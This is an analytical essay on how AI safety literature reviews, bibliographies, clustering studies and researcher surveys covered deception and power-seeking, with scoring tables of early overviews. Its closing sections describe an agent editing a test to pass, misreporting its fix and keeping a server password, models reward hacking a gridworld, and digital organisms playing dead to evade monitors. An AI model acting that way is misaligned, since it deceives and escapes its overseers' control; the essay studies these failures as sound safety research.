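The scores so far depend on what a few authors chose to write and how they arranged it. Counts of papers and surveys of researchers draw on many more people, so they should depend less on any one author's outline. They still depend on the choice of search terms or survey questions, which largely determines the results for deception and power-seeking.

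### Searching by keyword

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted each query in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, then used it in all three databases. They found that research had increased significantly since 2015. Interpretability, which they grouped with explainable AI, contributed most to the growth. They found very little work on AI policy before 2018.

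None of the 13 queries was for deception or power-seeking. The closest was for interruptibility and corrigibility. The query for AI ethics also matched anything containing "existential risk" and "AI", so a paper about an AI that seizes power may be in the sample under ethics.

Some queries were much easier to match than others. A paper counted towards explainability if it contained the word "explainable" and a term such as "machine learning", but it counted towards corrigibility only if it contained "AI", "risk" and either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility". The technical part of the sample therefore looks a lot like ordinary machine learning. Its most common journal was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249 articles, and 1,017 items in the sample had "decision trees" as a keyword. Much of this work probably has little to do with the systems that worried Everitt and colleagues.

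Juric and colleagues reported that interruptibility and reward hacking got less attention than other topics. They suggested that some organisations might be keeping such work private, as MIRI did with most of its research. They warned that a lot of interesting work appeared only in preprints or blogs, and they hadn't read every paper they counted.

Their priorities differed from their paper counts. They considered value alignment the most important topic in the long term, because a machine that shares our goals has no incentive to harm us. They doubted that explainability, the topic growing most, would help as much, since a system could give plausible but wrong explanations, which is close to a worry about deception. They also called mesa-optimizers an important concept, but said nobody had yet shown that it was relevant to current practice.

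### Counting by motive

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (December 2020) used almost the opposite rule. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel included a work only if concern about the safety of such AI directly motivated it, and excluded anything researchers would probably have written anyway. They admitted that judging motives is subjective, but without this test they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples.

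When a reader suggested some papers by Dan Hendrycks and others, Riedel added them but expected to drop them at the next review. He said Hendrycks's work was good but would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Hendrycks later led the 2021 roadmap for machine learning researchers. Excluding work that would exist anyway is reasonable for a database meant to help donors, but it makes the database a poor guide to how the alignment community differed from other machine learning researchers, because it leaves out much of the other researchers' safety work.

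Riedel and Deibel tried to include nearly every work that 17 safety organisations had produced since 2016 in traditional formats, such as papers and books. The database held about 360 of these works and about 570 other items, for which coverage was patchier. They sorted everything into two categories, technical safety and "meta" safety, which includes forecasting and governance. A paper on detecting deceptive models would be in the same category as a paper on decision theory, so the published counts can't show how much work there was on either topic.

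Even the total is hard to interpret. These are their counts of technical safety work in two consecutive years:

| What they counted | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional formats, safety organisations only | 73 | 50 |
| Traditional formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| With web content included | 125 | 161 |

Depending on the row, output fell by almost a third, fell by about a tenth, or rose by more than a quarter. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop in the first row. Recent papers are harder to find, but that should have reduced the count for meta safety too, and it didn't. They said their selection of blog posts was haphazard, and that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

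The database also draws partly on the community overviews. Riedel and Deibel found many of its entries in existing reviews and bibliographies, and their sources include Larks's reviews, the spreadsheet behind Shah's newsletter and the 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues. A paper that all of these missed was more likely to be missing from the database too.

### Clusters found by machine

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues used software to group 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. A language model called SPECTER converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects ended up close together. The k-means algorithm then divided the texts into five clusters by assigning each one to the nearest of five centres. Researchers who use k-means have to choose the number of clusters and name each one.

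The five clusters are named agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. None corresponds to deception or power-seeking, and neither term appears in any cluster's word cloud.

This is only weak evidence that researchers neglected the two dangers. With five clusters for 2,845 texts, only very broad subjects can have their own cluster. Each text also belongs to only one cluster, so if a paper on debate and a paper on interpretability each have a paragraph about deception, the software will most likely group them by their main subjects. In Shah's 2018–19 review, which a person arranged, remarks on deception are also scattered across sections.

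Kirchner and colleagues' clusters showed that theoretical work was concentrated on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the people in another survey in 2022 considered the Alignment Forum their main place to share research. A count of journal and conference papers alone would therefore leave out Christiano's forum post "What failure looks like", one of the most influential accounts of influence-seeking AI.

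### What researchers expected to go wrong

Publications are an indirect guide to what researchers believe, so Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers directly in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent an online survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Most of those invited worked at organisations such as CHAI, MIRI, CSER and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

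The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was the one that had happened:

- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking:** developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
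- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AIs pursue simple proxies, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- **War:** developments in AI worsen a war between humans.
- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.
- **Other scenarios:** anything else.

For each of the five named scenarios, including influence-seeking, the median answer was between 10% and 12.5% and the mean was between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%, and the highest mean, 25%.

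The averages were similar, but individual respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had low confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a total of 50%. That is more than the sum of their separate medians, which is at most 37.5%. This can happen when people put most of their probability on one scenario but disagree about which one. The gap suggests that respondents agreed more on the importance of misalignment than on how it would lead to disaster.

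All of these probabilities assume that a catastrophe has happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the survey's unpublished full results, gives a median of about 10% for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe. Multiplying this by the median for influence-seeking gives a little over 1%, but that is only a rough guide because individual estimates of the overall chance ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

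The survey is better evidence about power-seeking than about deception. Its description of the influence-seeking scenario omits a central part of Christiano's version, that the AIs would behave well until they were strong enough. Deception could also occur in the superintelligence scenario, and in the one about easy-to-measure goals if a system hides bad news to keep its numbers up. A respondent who mainly feared deceptive AI might have split that concern among three answers. Power-seeking is explicit in the influence-seeking scenario and implied by world domination in the superintelligence scenario, so the survey can't isolate concern about it either.

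A commenter on LessWrong objected that the survey's definition of catastrophe covered any disaster that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 would technically count if an aligned AI could have prevented it, even if nobody had built one. The survey's organisers had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have understood this. They also acknowledged that the scenarios weren't mutually exclusive, and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

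The results also depend on who replied. Researchers in government and policy leaned towards war and misuse, while technical researchers leaned towards failures of optimisation. Astral Codex Ten estimated the difference at roughly 10% against 15%. A survey of technical researchers alone would probably have given the misalignment scenarios somewhat more weight.

Another survey from 2021, described in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, went to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. One of its main questions was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The answers can show how worried respondents were about technical failure overall, but not whether they expected it to involve deception.

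### Why papers, headings and concern differ

Respondents gave "other" the highest median probability of any option, but most of the scenarios they described under it had no public write-up, so a count of papers would miss them. The rest had received less attention than the five scenarios on the list. Clarke and colleagues noted a similar mismatch for two of the listed scenarios, superintelligence and influence-seeking, which respondents found about equally likely even though people had scrutinised superintelligence far more.

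The number of papers on a problem measures output, which depends on how many people can work on the problem and how easily they can publish results. Riedel and Deibel warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper. How prominently a topic features in an outline reflects what one author thought readers needed. The same danger could therefore barely appear in Larks's reviews for donors and have its own heading in Nanda's overview for newcomers.

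In 2020, a researcher whose greatest fear was the data-centre AI that behaves well until its tests are over might have published nothing about it, because there was no such system to study. Someone writing an introduction might have given it a heading because newcomers always asked about it. A laboratory could have published ten papers on human feedback, none of which would have helped to detect it.

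Concern about a scenario also differs from a view about what to work on. One reader used the survey's probabilities to estimate how valuable research on cooperation was compared with research on alignment. The organisers replied that the scenarios overlap and that no field of research corresponds to exactly one of them. Improving some kinds of cooperation, for instance, could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

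### Categories in current counts and maps

More recent studies use larger samples or finer categories, but they still differ greatly in what they include. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science and Scopus for AI terms together with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added 117. After screening, they kept 383, about one in seven.

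They sorted these into eight types of risk, listed here from most to least common:

1. noise and outliers
2. lack of monitoring
3. system misspecification
4. lack of control enforcement
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions
8. undesirable behavior

The list has no category for deception or power-seeking. The closest of its eight categories is "undesirable behavior", which is also the rarest. Its representative papers are about corrigibility and about agents that modify their own code.

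Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used their results to argue that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues older traditions of engineering safety. Their sample supports the first claim well, since it includes a lot of work on ordinary reliability. It can't show how widespread concern about existential risk is in the field, because they excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and included only the most influential arXiv papers. They acknowledged both limits. The review also leaves out work published after their search ended on 1 November 2023.

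*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, covers what these counts and surveys left out. Its team processed every arXiv paper on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter, and organised about 800 links. They spent only around two hours on each entry and said they were specialists in almost none of it.

The review also matches research agendas to problems, using a list that another researcher drew up in 2023. The page *Orthodox Problems* lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address corrigibility. The corrigibility entry includes resistance to shutdown, so it covers part of power-seeking. But an agenda can be one person's project or the work of a large team, so 24 agendas need not mean four times as much research as six.

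Its categories of evaluations, or tests of AI models, contain 34 papers on capabilities, 13 on autonomy and 11 on situational awareness, which includes whether a model understands its own internal states. Situational awareness is directly relevant to the second of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deceptive alignment, so a test of it can provide evidence about that condition without showing that a model deceives anyone.

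Some entries on other subjects also mention deception. The entry on pragmatic interpretability, which uses lightweight tools on practical safety problems, lists detecting hidden goals as an aim. Inoculation prompting means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't become more inclined to misbehave in general. The entry on this method lists its assumptions, including that there are no mesa-optimizers and that deception without practice is hard. Anyone counting papers by heading would miss this mention of deception, even though it identifies a way the method could fail.

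Other recent work sorts the field by different questions. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) divides 497 alignment papers into 206 technical ones and 291 sociotechnical ones, and labels them by what they try to align AI with. The annotators marked 69 papers as having no clear target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has a separate heading for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. That heading covers an outcome that could result from deception, open power-seeking or a gradual transfer of decisions to machines.

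## Which overviews covered deception and power-seeking first

Most counts of papers have no category for deception or power-seeking, so they can't show whether community overviews or ML-facing lists covered these dangers first. Coverage levels can give a rough answer because each one describes a dated text.

The 2021 roadmap for machine learning researchers has subsections specific enough to score. Under the heading "Emergent Hazardous Capabilities", Hendrycks and colleagues explain that an advanced agent might deceive people without malice, simply because deception helps it win their approval. The roadmap scores 2 on deception for that explanation. It scores 1 on power-seeking, which a single sentence mentions, alongside self-preservation, as an unintended goal that researchers could try to detect. Both scores are minimums based on the version online in June 2022, which may differ from the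 September 2021 original.

| Date | Text | Kind | Deception | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Community, before the period | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | ML-facing | 2 | 1 |
| July 2016 | Taylor and colleagues | Disputed | 3 | 3 |
| November 2017 | Leike and colleagues, gridworlds | ML-facing | 3 | 1 |
| May 2018 | Everitt and colleagues | Community | 0 | 2 |
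| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues, reward modelling | ML-facing | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| December 2018 | Carroll | Community | 1 | At most 1 |
| December 2018 | Larks, 2018 edition | Community | 1 | 1 |
| August 2019 | Cottier and Shah | Community | 1 | 1 |
| December 2019 | Larks, 2019 edition | Community | 2 | 2 |
| January 2020 | Shah's yearly review, long version | Community | 2 | 2 |
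| 2020 | Shah's talk | Community | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | Hubinger's 11 proposals | Community | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| November 2020 | Hubinger's tree | Community | 3 | 0 |
| December 2020 | Koch | Community | 1 | 1 |
| September 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | ML-facing | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| December 2021 | Nanda | Community | 2 | 3 |

The last column covers power-seeking as a whole, so a text that discusses only resistance to shutdown gets no credit there. The table omits Steinhardt's overview, Critch's ranking and Christiano's tree because they have no scores.

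### Lead times

A lead time is the number of calendar months between the earliest text of each kind that reaches a given level or higher. The list by Taylor and colleagues at MIRI affects the results more than any other text, so the next table gives results for three ways of counting it. In all three columns, the absent supervisor problem counts as deception and the 2015 survey is left out.

| Failure mode and level | MIRI's list as ML-facing | MIRI's list as a community text | MIRI's list left out |
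|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, 1 | ML-facing by 30 months | ML-facing by 1 | ML-facing by 30 |
| Deception, 2 | ML-facing by 42 | ML-facing by 1 | ML-facing by 42 |
| Deception, 3 | ML-facing by 52 | Community by 16 | ML-facing by 36 |
| Power-seeking, 1 | ML-facing by 23 | ML-facing by 1 | ML-facing by 23 |
| Power-seeking, 2 | ML-facing by 22 | Community by at least 28 | Community by at least 6 |
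| Power-seeking, 3 | ML-facing by 65 | Community only | Community only |

If MIRI's list is ML-facing, ML-facing lists came first at every level, with leads ranging from just under two years to more than five. If it is a community text, community texts were the first to explain power-seeking and the first to give either danger a heading. The two "at least" figures are measured to November 2018, the date of the reward modelling paper, because its score of 1 is a minimum and it is the earliest other ML-facing list that could deserve a 2.

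The one-month leads are best treated as ties. "Concrete Problems" came out in June 2016 and MIRI's list in July, but MIRI's announcement linked to an earlier summary of the same eight topics. If that summary counts as publication, the order could reverse.

There is reasonable evidence for classifying MIRI's list as either ML-facing or community work. Everitt and colleagues grouped it with "Concrete Problems" and the gridworlds as an attempt to turn "lofty" problems into concrete machine learning ones. Leike and colleagues also cited it next to "Concrete Problems", among efforts to turn concerns about AI into technical problems. So a community overview and an ML-facing list both treated it as ML-facing. A month before the list came out, however, Amodei and colleagues had described MIRI as part of a "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning. MIRI also presented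 the list to its own circle. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) is the written version of a talk at EA Global 2016 that surveyed the same problems for a general audience. The speaker gave another version at a colloquium that MIRI ran with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

The ML-facing reading fits the definition used here, but people who say that mainstream lists were late probably mean lists by mainstream researchers. The column without MIRI's list is the fairest test of that claim. In that column, ML-facing lists were first on deception at every level, and community overviews were first to explain power-seeking.

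Whether the absent supervisor problem counts as deception matters less. If it doesn't, the gridworlds score 0 for deception, which changes only the results at level 3. The lead at that level is still 52 months if MIRI's list is ML-facing. If the list is a community text or is left out, only community texts have a heading for deception, unless the 2021 roadmap's subsection on honest and truthful outputs counts as one. A score of 3 for that subsection would be generous, because it is mostly about language models that make up explanations. With that score, the community lead would be 62 months if MIRI's list is a community text and 10 months if the list is left out.

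Including the 2015 survey has a larger effect. It explained both dangers more than a year before "Concrete Problems", so counting it makes community texts first at levels 1 and 2. But it doesn't support the claim about overviews from 2018 to 2021, because it was published before that period.

Two conclusions hold under all these choices. First, no community overview from 2018 to 2021 was the first text in the table to mention deception, explain deception or mention power-seeking. Second, alignment researchers wrote the first explanation of power-seeking, whether that was the 2015 survey, MIRI's list or the 2018 review. Who first gave either danger a heading depends on how one classifies MIRI's list.

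The result is similar for deceptive alignment, the narrower case. "Concrete Problems" mentioned something close to it 38 months before Cottier and Shah did. "AI Safety Gridworlds" explained it 26 months before Shah's yearly review, if we exclude MIRI's list and count the absent supervisor text. Only the FAQ below Hubinger's tree gave deceptive alignment a heading.

Each lead also depends on one or two texts. Without "Concrete Problems" and MIRI's list, the ML-facing overviews' lead in mentioning deception falls from 30 months to 13, and their lead in mentioning power-seeking falls from 23 months to 6. Both remaining leads depend on "AI Safety Gridworlds".

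The claim may sound plausible because of the choice of starting date. The texts that reverse the order came out in 2016 and 2017. Among texts from 2018 onward, the review by Everitt and colleagues explains power-seeking in May 2018, and the reward modelling paper only mentions it six months later. Larks's 2019 edition explains deception, and if the reward modelling paper deserves no more than a 1 on that topic, no ML-facing list explains it until 21 months after Larks.

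### Objections to the comparison

Several authors wrote for both audiences, so the two kinds of text aren't independent. The overlap is larger than the author lists suggest. Amodei and colleagues thanked Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's list, for discussions and comments. Their example of a mess hidden under a rug is the table's earliest explanation of deception in an ML-facing list. It comes from a discussion that they said "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of them, which appeared on the blog where Christiano wrote about controlling AI. Leike and colleagues thanked Bostrom, Christiano and Drexler for feedback on the gridworlds.

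This objection is correct, and it limits what the lead times can show. The earliest ML-facing passage drew on a community blog post, so the lead times can't show that an idea started in one group and spread to the other. They can still show what the same people chose to tell different readers. In 2016 Christiano and his co-authors told machine learning researchers about a robot that hides its mess. A way to explain deception to those readers already existed, so the lack of one can't be why any later ML-facing list said little about it.

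The 2018 review is also hard to classify, since it appeared at a mainstream AI conference. Counting it as ML-facing changes nothing for deception, where it scored 0, but weakens the claim for power-seeking. The earliest remaining community explanation of power-seeking is then Larks's 2019 edition. With MIRI's list left out, a community lead of at least 6 months becomes an ML-facing lead of 19 months, so the claim about power-seeking depends on counting the review as a community overview.

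Another objection is that Bostrom's book came out in 2014, before every text in the table except possibly the 2015 survey, so the first of the others to cover these topics may only have been the first to repeat his ideas. His book even discusses tripwires, which "Concrete Problems" recommends for catching reward hacking.

But everyone could read Bostrom's book, so its availability doesn't explain why they used it differently. Everitt and colleagues cited it on instrumental goals, paperclips and tripwires, but not on the treacherous turn. Leike and colleagues compared their absent supervisor problem to the treacherous turn. Amodei and colleagues cited the book as an example of the extreme scenarios they thought researchers could do without, yet they included a capable agent that sees through a trip wire. The lead times therefore measure how soon each kind of text used an available idea, not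 who discovered it. The first list aimed at ML researchers took about two years.

The last objection is that a survey of hundreds of works has room for many topics that a list of five problems has to leave out. Shah's yearly review supports this, because its score for deceptive alignment fell from 2 to 0 when he cut the text to a fifth of its length.

Long surveys did not come out ahead on deception, though, as they should have if length explained the results. The longer version of the 2018 review has about 20 pages of text before its references and scores 0. "Concrete Problems" is also a long paper, though it has only five headings, and its remarks on deception are inside sections about other problems, where a survey could also have put them. Length matters most at level 1, since a passing mention takes only a sentence. A heading takes up a much larger share of a short list, so MIRI's decision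 to give one of its eight topics to the two dangers is stronger evidence of priority than a subsection in a long survey.

### What an early heading was worth

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that safety research should begin early. They cited a report for the Department of Defense which found that roughly 75% of the most critical decisions affecting a system's safety come early in its development. They also argued that people need time to find the flaws in safety methods, because even experts can miss a flaw for years. Their example was a peer-reviewed proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The proof went unchallenged for years before someone found the mistake.

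This is a good argument for starting research early, but a weaker one for being first to list a danger. The 75% figure is about decisions on how to build a system. A heading in an overview affects safety only if someone then designs, trains or tests a system differently. So it is better to judge an early category by whether it later helped anyone recognise or test for the failure.

It helps to distinguish reward hacking, deception and power-seeking because one incident can involve all three. Suppose an AI agent is asked to fix a bug and engages in reward hacking by editing the automated test so that the broken program passes. If it then reports that it fixed the bug, because an honest report would lower its score, it is also deceptive. If it keeps a password to a larger server because the access may be useful in future jobs, it is seeking power. An engineer who knows only about reward hacking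 might restore the test and never look for the password.

### Reward hacking

Lists written for ML researchers did best on reward hacking. "Concrete Problems" gave it a heading in June 2016, 23 months before the 2018 review did. Reward hacking had already been observed by then, and the paper described a circuit evolved to keep time that instead became a radio and picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. By 2024, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* could cite a real-world case for each of the three problems it re-examined, though it also looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks handled poorly.

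Amodei and colleagues also predicted that an agent that finds an easy way to get a high reward "won't be inclined to stop". *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes a similar result in an experiment from June 2026. It trained language models on the absent supervisor environment using GRPO, a method that has a model make a group of attempts and reinforces those that do better than the rest. The models quickly settled on the short path across the penalised tile, and their visible reward rose sharply while the hidden reward stayed near zero.

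The safe path was no harder to walk, but the models started with such a strong tendency to head straight for the goal that they didn't explore enough to find the safe path. GRPO can't reinforce a path that no attempt has taken. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had a smaller but still clear gap between visible and hidden reward, and it also settled on the shortcut first.

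This result is good evidence for the prediction about reward hacking but poor evidence about deception. A deceptive agent would need to know both paths and take the long one to impress a supervisor who was watching. A model that never finds the long path can't do that. The two algorithms from 2017 came closer to deception because their behaviour depended on the supervisor.

So the early category was useful, though not quite for its original purpose. Leike and colleagues turned a concern about agents that fake their way through tests into a small program that anyone could run. Almost nine years later, it exposed a cruder failure in a kind of system they hadn't tested. No community overview in the table came with a similar program. In the gridworlds paper, Leike and colleagues also warned that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove its absence, so a future model that always takes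 the long path could still be unsafe.

### Deception

The 2021 roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues gives an example closer to deception. Digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve, came to detect when they were being monitored. They would "play dead" to get past the monitor and behave differently afterwards.

The organisms in this example did not need to plan. Evolution kept the variants that stayed still under observation because they survived. This case fits the 2017 description of the problem well, since that description covers any system that behaves differently when nobody is supervising it. The 2019 account by Hubinger and colleagues fits less well because it requires a system that understands its own training. Their account covers more capable systems, which might fool a test they had never encountered, whereas the organisms had adapted to one particular monitor.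 But an engineer who looked only for a system with a long-term plan would miss the organisms.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested testing methods for finding hidden behaviour by deliberately planting such behaviour in a model and seeing whether the method detects it. Without planted examples, nobody knows how many deceptive models a test has missed. The approach works only as far as planted deception resembles the kind that training might produce. They also warned that a dangerous capability may seem to be gone when training has only hidden or partly removed it. Community writers had similar concerns about transparency tools, but Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed an experiment that a machine learning researcher could start immediately.

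### Power-seeking and shutdown

Power-seeking is harder to detect from a score. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, from April 2026, includes a version of the 2017 off-switch task in which the visible and hidden rewards are always equal. Pressing the button that disables the interruption creates no gap between them, so an evaluator has to watch what the agent does. The absent supervisor environment is easier to evaluate because taking the shortcut makes the two rewards differ.

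The same study also turned its five gridworld problems into office tasks, such as moving a database and reviewing compliance. The gridworld instructions never mention safety or hidden rewards, so the agent has to learn from experience what is dangerous. The off-switch problem has therefore remained useful to researchers, but it covers only one part of power-seeking, since an agent could leave the off switch alone and still collect passwords.

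Leike and colleagues' 2018 reward modelling paper is more helpful with the passwords, because an investigator could search a computer's logs for several of the acts it lists as bad incentives, such as disabling monitoring. Its score for power-seeking is so low because it doesn't explain why agents with unrelated goals would do these things.

The community overviews that explain instrumental convergence, by contrast, give a reason to expect such acts from an agent whose task has nothing to do with power, such as one that fixes bugs, but they give little detail about what the first small instance would look like. An engineer deciding whether to worry about the agent that kept a password would want that explanation, but the 2018 list would be more useful to one who hadn't yet found the password.
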